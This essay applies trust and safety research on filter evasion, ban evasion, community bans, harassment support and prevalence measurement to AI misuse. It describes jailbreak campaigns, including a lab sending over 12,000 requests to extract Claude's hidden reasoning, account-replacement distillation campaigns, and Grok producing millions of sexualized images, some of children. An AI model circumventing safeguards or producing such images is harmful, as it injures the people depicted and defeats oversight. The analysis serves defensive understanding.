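
Some people get around a rule by noticing which posts disappear and changing the next one, and the moderators then change the filter. Trust and safety teams expect this contest to continue as long as somebody gains from the abuse, so they judge a defense partly by how much work it takes to defeat. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 specialists in areas such as scams and child safety. The specialists expected generative AI to help attackers first, by letting them produce more material faster, and defenders later.

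### From word filters to behavior

Users often start adapting when a platform bans certain words. After Instagram banned some hashtags used for sharing posts that promoted eating disorders, users began to misspell them. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied the altered tags, and Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that posts using them mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider eating disorder community. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts and found that altered spellings became more common over time.

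According to Georgia Tech's headline, the ban also made things worse, but the difference between the two groups of posts doesn't prove that. The people who learned new spellings may already have been the most unwell. Unusual spellings also help members of a group recognize each other, so people may use them for reasons other than avoiding a filter. Chancellor suggested letting people search for the tags and showing them links to organizations that can help. That seems much better for someone who is ill than banning more words, though it wouldn't stop a spammer.

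A platform can widen its filter to catch the new spellings and code words, but it will then flag more innocent posts. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied two hateful Reddit forums for *You Can't Stay Here* (2017). A program picked out the 100 words most characteristic of each forum. The researchers then checked how people across Reddit used those words, and counted only 23 from the racist forum and 18 from the forum that mocked fat people as definite hate speech. The rejected words included "IQ," "welfare" and "cellulite." A filter that also blocked the rejected words would have caught more abuse, but it would have blocked many ordinary posts about government budgets or skin too.

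In *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team recalls that abusers misspelled slurs, put text inside images and changed their code words weekly. Moderation teams therefore turned to behavioral signals, such as an account's age, how fast it posts, and whether it acts together with others. A misinformation classifier could work better by mostly ignoring what posts said and looking at how fast and in what pattern people reshared them.

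Suppose a man who wants to frighten his former partner obtains forty threatening messages, each in a different voice. A filter that looks for repeated text will miss them. But if he sends them all to her from forty accounts he opened that same afternoon, the pattern is obvious. To hide it, he would have to let the accounts age, give each one a plausible history and spread the messages over weeks, which is far more work than rewording a threat.

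Behavioral signals produce false positives too. News of an earthquake spreads as fast as a coordinated lie, fans organize to promote a singer, and honest newcomers have new accounts. These signals are better for choosing what to investigate than for deciding whom to ban.

### Recognizing someone who comes back

A banned user can often just open another account. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) looked for signs that link the two accounts. They started with groups of Wikipedia accounts that moderators had traced to the same person or organization. Within each group, they paired a banned account with one created after the ban. They found 32,661 pairs and studied the first from each group, 8,551 in all. On average, then, each person or organization had returned nearly four times.

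Banned users who came back had behaved more like regular editors than those who did not. Their first accounts lasted a median of 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for the others. They also swore less and were less likely to have an obscene username. Evaders who already know how to pass for ordinary editors are harder to spot when they return.

Evaders still kept many of their habits. They chose similar usernames, edited the same pages and wrote in a similar style. Using these signs, a classifier could score an evader's new account above an ordinary newcomer's about 85% of the time. That isn't accurate enough to ban newcomers automatically, because honest newcomers far outnumber evaders. The method worked much better once someone had reported the new account for abuse, when it could usually rank the correct earlier account first in a list of candidates.

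These results cover only evaders whom Wikipedia caught, so the most careful ones are missing. Niverthi and colleagues also cite a figure from Reddit that moderators identify only 10% of evaders. Reddit can count only the evaders it has detected in some other way, so the true share could be even lower. AI developers also have difficulty detecting evaders. OpenAI, for example, failed to spot the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case.

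IP addresses are a simpler clue, but two people in the same place may share one. A service could instead require everyone to prove their identity. Wikipedia doesn't, partly because exposure could threaten some contributors' careers or safety.

### Shared databases and the price of an account

Platforms save work by sharing what they have found. NCMEC shares hashes of known child sexual abuse images, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism does the same for violent extremist material. According to Kelley and colleagues, the forum's database held over 2.3 million hashes by early 2024, covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. Once one service has identified an image, others can recognize copies without having a reviewer look at them.

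Hash matching has worked well against abuse images because offenders have historically circulated the same several hundred thousand of them. In the first half of 2026, it accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to NCMEC. A classifier for new material accounted for another 2,018. These reports may undercount new images because they are harder to detect.

Generative AI weakens this defense by making it easy to produce images that match nothing in a database. In 2023 NCMEC received a million reports in one day because of one viral meme, and NCMEC could handle them only because software grouped the reports. A million different generated images would be much harder to handle.

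A shared list of jailbreaks would go out of date quickly because users can reword a prompt in seconds. Information about the people behind an operation stays useful longer. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, then passed further signs of the group's activity to other companies and the authorities.

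Services can also make new accounts less useful, by limiting how many messages they can send or stopping them from contacting strangers, or harder to get, by asking for a phone number or payment card. These measures also burden honest newcomers, so many services save the strictest checks for accounts that look suspicious. Anthropic, for example, can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country.

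### Closing whole communities

Platforms sometimes ban an entire community. In the summer of 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, which had more than 150,000 subscribers, and the racist forum r/CoonTown, which had more than 20,000. Chandrasekharan and colleagues matched people who had posted there with similar users of related forums that stayed open. After the ban, 21% of the r/fatpeoplehate group stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matches. The difference was smaller for r/CoonTown, where 19% stopped, compared with 16% of their matches.

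Those who stayed used far less hate speech. Relative to the matched users, their use of words the researchers had confirmed as hateful fell by 91% among r/fatpeoplehate users and 81% among r/CoonTown users. Their use of words from the full 100-word lists fell by 82% and 59%.

Some of this drop was almost automatic, because Reddit had removed the places where people used these words most. The results from other subreddits are more informative. Former members became much more active in over a thousand of them, but the ban caused no significant change in hate speech there. Reddit also closed several copycat forums before they could grow. However, the researchers took their word lists from posts made before the ban. If members had switched to new code words, as the Instagram users did, the researchers would have counted them as reformed.

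Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the ban worked for Reddit but probably didn't make the internet less hateful. They wrote that Reddit had made r/fatpeoplehate's users "someone else's problem," and they found 1,536 of the group's usernames on Voat, a rival site where members had regrouped.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues studied two other communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved after Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. Members of r/Incels moved after Reddit banned the forum in November 2017. The table compares the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

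| Community | Users before | Users after | Posts and comments before | Posts and comments after | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 37, then 69 |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 | 20, then 181 |

The first community lost about half its users and the second lost seven-eighths. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that both moves significantly reduced daily posts, active users and newcomers. The incels' total posts for the whole period still rose, so the initial drop in posting may not have lasted.

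The higher averages don't mean that moving made people post more, because the members who moved were already the most active. Those whom the researchers could identify on both sites posted less afterward. But r/The_Donald's users became more toxic and more hostile toward groups such as Democrats and leftists, according to automated measures, while most of the changes among incels were not statistically significant.

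The Reddit study looks more favorable to bans mainly because it measured what happened on Reddit. A platform that wants to protect its own users has good reason to close a hateful forum. The effect on everyone else depends on whether a smaller, angrier group does more harm than a larger one. Fewer people will see the smaller group's posts, but it might organize harassment more effectively without outside moderators. Neither study measured offline harm.

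Graduated penalties can also give a community time to prepare for the next penalty, as happened with r/The_Donald. Reddit hid the forum from its search results and front page in June 2019, partly as a warning. The forum's moderators responded by creating the backup website and advertising it to members, and Reddit did not act again for months. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting before a toxic community is large enough to survive a move. But a platform that acts earlier has less evidence and will close some communities that would have reformed.

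### A hundred attempts at a jailbreak

Jailbreak research usually measures only part of the contest between platforms and users who adapt to get around their rules. Researchers send a model a set of disguised harmful requests and report the share that succeed. Some let an automated attacker try many times, but the attacker rarely has an account that could be banned.

Suppose a user has a 1% chance of success with each attempt. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

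1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A model that blocks 99% of attempts therefore offers little protection against someone with a free afternoon. Now suppose that each failed attempt also carries a 20% chance of a ban. The chance that the user fails but keeps the account is 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. The chance of succeeding before a ban, within 100 attempts, is:

0.01 × (1 + 0.792 + 0.792² + … + 0.792^99) ≈ 0.01 / (1 − 0.792) ≈ 5%

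The model is no harder to jailbreak than before. The user simply gets about five attempts, on average, instead of up to 100. If the user can open new accounts and goes through ten of them, the chance climbs again:

1 − (1 − 0.048)^10 ≈ 39%

If the developer recognized half of the nine replacement accounts before the user made any attempts with them, the chance would fall to about 24%. Halving the success rate of each attempt would reduce it to 22%. In this example, recognizing returning users helps about as much as a large improvement in the model's defenses, but a test of single attempts would measure only the improvement in defenses.

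The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Users learn from their failures, which raises their chances. But if the model has learned to refuse a topic however the user phrases it, the hundredth attempt may fail just as the first did. Developers can also fix a weakness partway through a user's attempts.

A 20% chance of a ban per refusal would also be harsh on honest users. A novelist whose requests the model wrongly refused five times would have a 67% chance of losing the account. A developer could reduce this risk by warning users first or checking the rest of the account, but either step would give a determined attacker more attempts.

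Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real search of this kind. An AI lab sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but some worked, and the lab used those for a larger campaign. Even if each technique had a one in 10,000 chance of working, 12,000 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of at least one success.

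### How developers follow accounts

AI developers investigate accounts as well as individual prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. For each case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators examined who the users were, how they behaved, and what they wrote.

One group of accounts asked ChatGPT for polite emails inviting US officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting. Each email could have come from an ordinary recruiter. But the users were mostly active during business hours in mainland China and hid their location with VPNs. Their company was supposedly in Hong Kong, yet they wrote in the simplified characters typical of the mainland. Any one of these signs would fit many honest people, and even together they don't prove the users were spies. OpenAI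 banned the accounts but said only that their tactics indicated a possible recruitment attempt. It found no evidence that any target replied.

Individual conversations revealed even less in a dating scam that Anthropic found in April 2026. A China-based company used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictional people, who chatted with at least 25,000 users over two weeks. The company told users that everyone on its apps was human, and charged them to keep chatting. The instructions it gave Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the conversations Anthropic sampled. A test of whether the model refuses harmful requests would probably have missed this, because the harm came from what the company told users outside the chat.

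The former Meta employee argues that chatbots give safety teams fewer behavioral signals, because most conversations involve one person and nobody reshares anything. This is true of someone acting alone, but organized groups reveal a great deal by using chatbots for office work. The Cambodian operators of another dating scam had ChatGPT write daily reports on their victims, and a few workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

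Bans often fail to keep such groups out. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic also says Alibaba ran a campaign that used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

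Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization so that it can act against all of them together. It has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, and such copying differs from abuse of a person. But these competitors use fake identities and replacement accounts, as spammers have for decades.

These reports are good evidence that developers already use trust and safety methods, but they don't show how well the methods work. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are not typical misuse. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many operations they missed.

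### When there is no account to ban

Account bans can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model at home, and users of hosted models can switch to another model or provider. According to Anthropic, employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's best-protected public model and switched to an older Anthropic model and another company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

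OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts, and locally run AI models.

Driving people to another model can still reduce harm if that model is less capable. Anthropic's classifiers blocked its stronger models from helping a researcher who was studying dangerous changes to bird flu. The researcher used weaker ones, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help. This advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve. The developer also can no longer see what the person is doing, much as Reddit could no longer see what its banned communities were doing after they left.

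Bans also work better against some harms than others. A dating scam needs thousands of messages a day, so losing its accounts every week is expensive even if the operators always return. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one complete answer and can abandon the account afterward. A ban then comes too late, so the developer has to rely on refusals and classifiers, or on checking users before giving them access. Anthropic now believes the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programs for trusted users.

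## What people who help targets of harassment learned

A moderator usually judges one reported message at a time, but the target has to live with all of them. Suppose the woman whose former partner posted her address gets a text from an unknown number that reads "Nice new car." A moderator would see a compliment, but she has told nobody about the car, so she takes the text to mean that he is watching the house.

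People who help targets therefore treat harassment as a campaign, in which the history between two people can matter more than the wording of any single message. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) describes several kinds. In dogpiling, many accounts attack one person at once, and the target has to report each account separately, which makes the ordeal worse. Some campaigns move between social media, email and the phone, so each company sees only its own part. In chaining, a harasser replaces every suspended account with a new one.

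A harasser who evades a ban often wants the target to know he is back, while most other ban evaders try to hide their return. He may choose a similar username or boast that the suspension failed. The target may then recognize him sooner than a classifier could, but that helps only if the platform lets her connect the new report to the old ones.

### Three weeks of reports to Twitter

In November 2014 Twitter made the nonprofit Women, Action, and the Media (WAM!) an authorized reporter, which meant that WAM! could file reports for other people and Twitter would give those reports special attention. In three weeks WAM! received 811 reports through a web form, judged 317 genuine, and opened 161 cases with Twitter. Twitter suspended 70 accounts, warned 18 and deleted one, so it acted in 55% of the cases. Matias and colleagues, who included WAM!'s founder, analyzed the records.

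| What the 317 genuine reports described | Share |
|---|---|
| The person reporting was not the target | 57% |
| Someone had already told Twitter at least once | 67% |
| The harassment began more than three weeks earlier | 29% |
| The harassment also took place on other services | 17% |
| Only one account was responsible | 67% |

The last two rows suggest that large campaigns were a minority, even among people upset enough to contact a nonprofit. But these figures come from the initial forms, and some people named more accounts later.

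Twitter acted on 16 reports of violent threats and declined five. It acted on seven reports of doxxing (publishing someone's private information) and declined 13. WAM!'s reviewers blamed a trick they called "tweet and delete," in which a harasser would post an address, leave it up long enough for others to copy, and then remove it. Twitter required a link to the post and rejected screenshots, so the target had no evidence Twitter would accept. Screenshots are easy to fake, but a platform that keeps deleted posts for a while could check them against its own records.

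Nobody knows how often Twitter acted on similar reports from ordinary users, so the 55% doesn't show that the special channel worked. WAM! also passed on only the cases it believed in. The odds that Twitter would act were 5.5 times higher when WAM! had recorded an assessment of the target's safety, possibly because reviewers put more work into those cases.

### Helping one person

Someone helping the woman with the new car would start with her immediate safety, asking whether he could get into the house and whether she has somewhere else to sleep. She may want to call the police, but people who wrote to WAM! repeatedly said that the police had said they could do nothing, or had sent them back to companies like Twitter.

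Next, the helper should save the evidence by recording each message with its link, date and account name before reporting anything. If the woman reports his account first and the platform suspends it, the messages may disappear before the police see them. Partly for this reason, Twitter began offering people an emailed copy of their reports in March 2015.

A target of harassment should have someone else read most of her messages. A friend can take over her inbox, pick out the threats, and tell her only what she needs to know. Matias and colleagues call such helpers delegates and think platforms should give them a simple way to prove they have the target's permission. In 2014 Twitter sometimes accepted WAM!'s reports on a target's behalf and sometimes insisted that the target file one herself, and WAM! couldn't predict which. A language model could now do some of the work of sorting messages.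 Specialists in workshops held by Kelley and colleagues also hoped generative AI could support users directly.

The helper can then report the messages, through a trusted organization if one will take the case. But the woman should decide whether to report them. She may fear that a ban will provoke the harasser, or she may not want her employer to find out.

HeartMob, a support site that the advocacy group Hollaback! launched in January 2016, leaves most of these choices to the target. Blackwell, Dimond and colleagues describe how it works in *Classification and Its Consequences for Online Harassment* (2017). A target describes what happened, with screenshots if they wish, and chooses whether to ask for help, what kind, and whether anyone outside the site may see the case. Volunteers vetted by staff send supportive messages or help with reports to platforms. By February 2017 the site had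 1,455 approved volunteers and 98 approved accounts for targets, or about 15 volunteers for each.

Blackwell and colleagues interviewed 18 targets and volunteers. Targets found it validating when other people called their experience harassment. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, users also felt less isolated and less fearful. Right To Be, which now runs HeartMob, cites this study and one other in calling the site an "evidence-based promising practice." That label is generous for 18 interviews with no comparison group, especially since one of the researchers had helped design the site. The study suggests that targets need validation and support, which a count of removed posts can't measure, but it doesn't show that any harassment stopped.

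Helpers should leave choices with the target but shouldn't ask them to choose the punishment. If a target reports a fellow attendee under a software conference's code of conduct, the organizers can ask what would make them feel safe, but the organizers should decide on any penalty themselves so that the harasser doesn't blame the target for it.

Helping targets of harassment takes a lot of work. WAM!'s reviewers wrote nearly 60,000 words to targets and to each other in three weeks, and some of what they had to read was disturbing.

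### A chatbot hears one side

A platform can look at both accounts in a dispute, but a chatbot has only what its user tells it. If a man says his former partner is stalking him and asks for forty messages to scare her off, the model can't check his story with her. She may not be a customer, and she may not know that a model wrote the messages she receives.

People targeted with Grok, xAI's chatbot, could at least see the altered pictures of themselves, because Grok posted them publicly on X. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also owned X. According to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025. Anyone on X could ask Grok's account to undress the person in a photo or put them in a bikini.

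Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. They and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X, each estimated how many were sexualized. Bouchaud (2025) made an earlier count in *Grok Unleashed* for the nonprofit AI Forensics.

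| Source | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1–7 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | December 29–January 8 | 65% were sexualized, or about 3 million in all |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25–January 1 | 53% contained people in minimal clothing |

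The Center counted any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear, so Musk's own bikini picture would qualify. None of these counts could distinguish people who had consented from those who had not. The Center also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. With sampling error alone, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000.

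### What the company and regulators did

Musk at first laughed at the images, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026). On January 8, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of pictures. A week later the company said it had stopped the account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes, and would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

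These restrictions had large gaps. The next day, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images with a button on X and on Grok's own site and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). Grok's account mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) shows that the problem remained in June. Reuters found that Grok would still sexualize people after a user said they did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

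Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12, but decided three weeks later that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. British online safety law covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, offers search or produces pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. So Ofcom could investigate when a woman's picture appeared on X, but it might not have been able to if someone had made the same picture in a separate app and emailed it to her colleagues.

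In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had not reached a provisional finding that month, but it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

The European Commission had not finished its own investigation by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed a new law. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its services, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item."

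On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a product that was falling behind. The developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Three teenagers in Tennessee had already sued, alleging that abusers used one girl's yearbook and homecoming photos.

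### What practitioners already knew

Only some familiar defenses would have helped with Grok. An adult can use hash matching to protect her own intimate pictures by making a hash on her phone and sharing only that, without sending the picture to a stranger. But Grok made a new picture for every request, so hashing could only have stopped people from reposting the same picture.

X also did a poor job of removing the images. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still on the site. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct URL could open the image, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

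Blocking the requests would have prevented far more harm. Willner says users weren't trying very hard to disguise what they wanted, and some typed a single word such as "strip." The classifier he built looks only for requests to alter photos of real people, so it shouldn't flag edits to pictures of fictional characters. He concludes that companies that don't prevent this abuse have decided not to. He sells such classifiers, but xAI's actions support his conclusion, since the company announced a block on these edits within about two weeks of the surge.

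Bystander reporting is also an old idea. Most of WAM!'s reports came from someone other than the target, and Twitter opened its own reporting tools to bystanders in December 2014. But at the height of the surge, Grok was posting more than five images a second. Even a friend who reported a picture within minutes could be too late to stop strangers from saving it.

In the Grok case, a suitable practice existed and would probably have worked, which meets two conditions of the strong claim that trust and safety knowledge would have prevented AI failures. It's much harder to believe that nobody at the company knew about the practice, because X is the service that gave WAM! its special status in 2014. Some of that knowledge may have left with the staff Musk cut. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. But a company doesn't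 need a specialist to foresee that people will abuse a tool that undresses strangers.

### Reports from people who aren't users

Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages include an article on reporting, blocking and removing content from Claude, and others on police requests and security flaws. A reporting page is most useful to outsiders who can identify something the model made, such as a picture labeled with the model's name. The woman with forty text messages has nothing that links them to a model.

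A developer that stores conversations could search them for the exact text she reports. It shouldn't tell her whose account matched, because a stalker could use the same form to find out what his target had been writing. A match should lead to a review of the account rather than an automatic ban, since WAM! also received false reports from people trying to silence someone. The search would fail if the man had reworded the messages before sending them or used a model on his own computer.

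Laws that rely on reports have a similar weakness. New rules in the United States and Britain require platforms to remove intimate images made with AI within 48 hours, but the target usually has to find them first. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including about one in six of the women. Only eight of the 50 had fake pictures online when the researchers looked. Another 22 appeared on pages that advertised undressing tools next to their names or portraits. A deadline for removing pictures does nothing about those pages, so Shultz and colleagues want regulators to act without waiting for a complaint.

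### Refusing the wrong person

Developers could also take these lessons too far. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a furious message to a former partner. The user could be a harasser, or could be telling one to stop, and both may say that they are the victim. Even people who investigate can find it hard to tell harassers from targets. In WAM!'s data, 27 accounts, or 15% of all the reported targets, appeared as the harasser in some reports and the target in others. Some may have fought back, and others may have been the subject of false reports.

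Platforms sometimes punish people for being angry at someone powerful. Blackwell and colleagues describe a transgender woman whom Twitter sanctioned for swearing at the US vice president's account. The sanction outraged users who had unsuccessfully reported racist posts by white supremacists.

If a model refuses everyone, it also denies help to people who may have nobody else to ask. A target might want help with a police statement that quotes the threats word for word. She may need her harasser's address to apply for a court order, and a stalker would also ask for someone's address.

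The model can often avoid guessing who the victim is by considering how its answer could be used. A target can use one angry message telling someone never to write again, and that message would add little to a harassment campaign. Targets have hardly any use for forty messages in forty voices, and a request to undress a stranger's photo is easy to refuse whoever is asking. The request for an address is harder to handle, because the model could decline to look it up and explain how a court can deliver papers to someone whose address the applicant doesn't know, but that would be slower for a woman who needs protection this week.

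## Measuring harm among real users

Facebook used to define success by measures such as operational efficiency, according to *Understanding the Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2018), the guide to its first public figures on enforcement. But a team can clear its queue every day and still miss most of the abuse. Trust and safety teams now use several better measures, though each has gaps.

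| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | Posts the platform acted on | Posts it never found, and how many people saw the others first |
| User reports | Complaints from users | People who block the abuser, leave or stay silent |
| Proactive rate | Of the posts acted on, the share the platform found before anyone reported them | Posts it didn't act on |
| Prevalence | The share of views that contain a violation | Harm that breaks no rule, or that a reviewer can't recognize |
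| Surveys of experience | The share of people who say something happened to them | People who have quit the service or don't answer |

Removals and harm can rise together. Suppose users post a million violating items in January and the platform removes 800,000. In June they post two million and it removes 1.5 million. Removals have nearly doubled, but the violating items left on the site have increased from 200,000 to 500,000.

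The opposite can also happen. Meta took down much less content in early 2025 after it relaxed its enforcement, while bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the increase to a spike in March. Rounding could account for much of this small change, but the drop in removals clearly didn't mean there was less bullying.

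The number of user reports depends heavily on how easy they are to file. A simpler form can produce more reports even if the amount of abuse hasn't changed, and people running a harassment campaign can file hundreds of false ones.

The proactive rate is the share of removed posts that a platform found itself. Facebook (2021) raised its rate for hate speech from 23.6% to over 97%. But a platform can raise this rate by ignoring user reports. If it removes 970 posts it found itself and 30 that users reported, its rate is 97%. If it then ignores every user report, its rate rises to 100%. Facebook acknowledged that the proactive rate doesn't show what its systems miss, and called prevalence its most important metric.

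### Prevalence and what it costs

Prevalence comes from a random sample of what people saw:

prevalence = (views of violating content in the sample) / (all views in the sample)

Because the platform samples views rather than posts, a post that a million people saw is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post that one person saw. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The measure captures every kind of failure, including posts that reviewers reached too late or wrongly left up and posts nobody detected. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (Facebook, 2020) gave the company's first estimate for hate speech, 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views.

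To measure something this rare, a platform needs a very large sample. Suppose the true prevalence, p, is 5 in 10,000, and the platform wants its estimate to fall within 20% of that (between 4 and 6) 95% of the time. The number of items it needs is:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × 0.2²) = 3.84 × 0.9995 / (0.0005 × 0.04) ≈ 192,000

The 1.96 comes from the fact that 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the average. Reviewers would find only about 96 violations among the 192,000 items, and at 30 seconds an item, the work would take 1,600 hours. Estimates of the same precision for 20 languages would need 20 such samples, and halving the margin of error would quadruple the work. Platforms can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts that a classifier rates as risky and then weighting the results, but they still have to check many other posts to find violations the classifier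 misses.

Reviewers' mistakes matter a lot when violations are this rare. If they wrongly label one innocent post in 2,000 as a violation, an estimate of 5 in 10,000 becomes 10 in 10,000. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organized their work, which affected how they labeled the samples.

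Meta now uses AI to help measure prevalence, which should make large samples much cheaper. But if similar models both remove posts and label the sample, any abuse they all fail to recognize will stay on the site and go uncounted, so people still need to check part of the sample.

### The Béjar surveys

Between July and September 2021, people saw bullying or harassment in 5 or 6 of every 10,000 views on Instagram, according to Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021). Around the start of that period, the company surveyed a random sample of Instagram users about their experiences in the previous seven days. In that survey, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls aged 13 to 15 said they had been bullied. The survey figures come from internal Instagram slides (2024) that became public as a court exhibit.

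Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned as a consultant, pushed for the survey. He told Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* that teams would set goals based on the harm users experienced, but those goals disappeared when senior executives reviewed them. In the fall of 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg about his own daughter's experiences on Instagram, and in November 2023 he testified to the US Senate that the company had ignored his warnings, as Fortune (2023) reported. He argued that the gap between Meta's low prevalence figures and its users' answers showed that the company was using the wrong definitions.

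Meta's spokesman replied that the survey covered users worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted sexual advances, according to *His job was to make Instagram safe* (2023). The first objection is weak, since Meta's prevalence samples also cover many regions. The objection about definitions is fairer, and it also applies to bullying. The survey asked whether anyone had insulted, disrespected, threatened or excluded the person, among other things, so a 14-year-old whose friends left him out of a group chat could honestly answer yes. Meta's prevalence figure, by contrast, leaves out any bullying that a reviewer could recognize only with more information, such as a report from the target.

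Part of the gap also arises because prevalence counts views and the survey counts people. Suppose a teenager sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week. At a prevalence of 5.5 in 10,000 views, she will see an average of 0.77 bullying posts a week. If bullying posts reach everyone evenly, more than half of teenagers will see at least one each week. A cruel comment that ruins a boy's week may add only a few views to the total.

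People have also misused the survey's broadest figure. About half of respondents (51.6%) had experienced at least one problem in the past week, but the list of problems included too many ads and the app crashing. The survey's more specific results are more useful. Of those who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% had received some in direct messages, which a sample of posts from people's feeds would miss. After a bad experience, people most often blocked or muted the account, so a count of user reports would also miss many of these experiences.

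Any measure based on rules will miss some abuse. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Ravi Iyer gives the example of someone who writes "nice sweater" to another person. The message breaks no policy, even when it is abuse. Iyer, who used to count bullying and hate speech at Meta, recalls that the company could get its numbers fairly low partly because it had defined the problem itself. He suggests asking people whether someone has bullied them, as regulators in Australia and Britain increasingly do, and comparing the answers across platforms.

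Surveys can also test whether a change to the product helped. Instagram withheld recent changes from a group of users and asked them the same questions as other users. People who had the changes were less likely to report seeing disturbing violence, but more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. A fall in prevalence over time is weaker evidence, because it could have happened without the changes.

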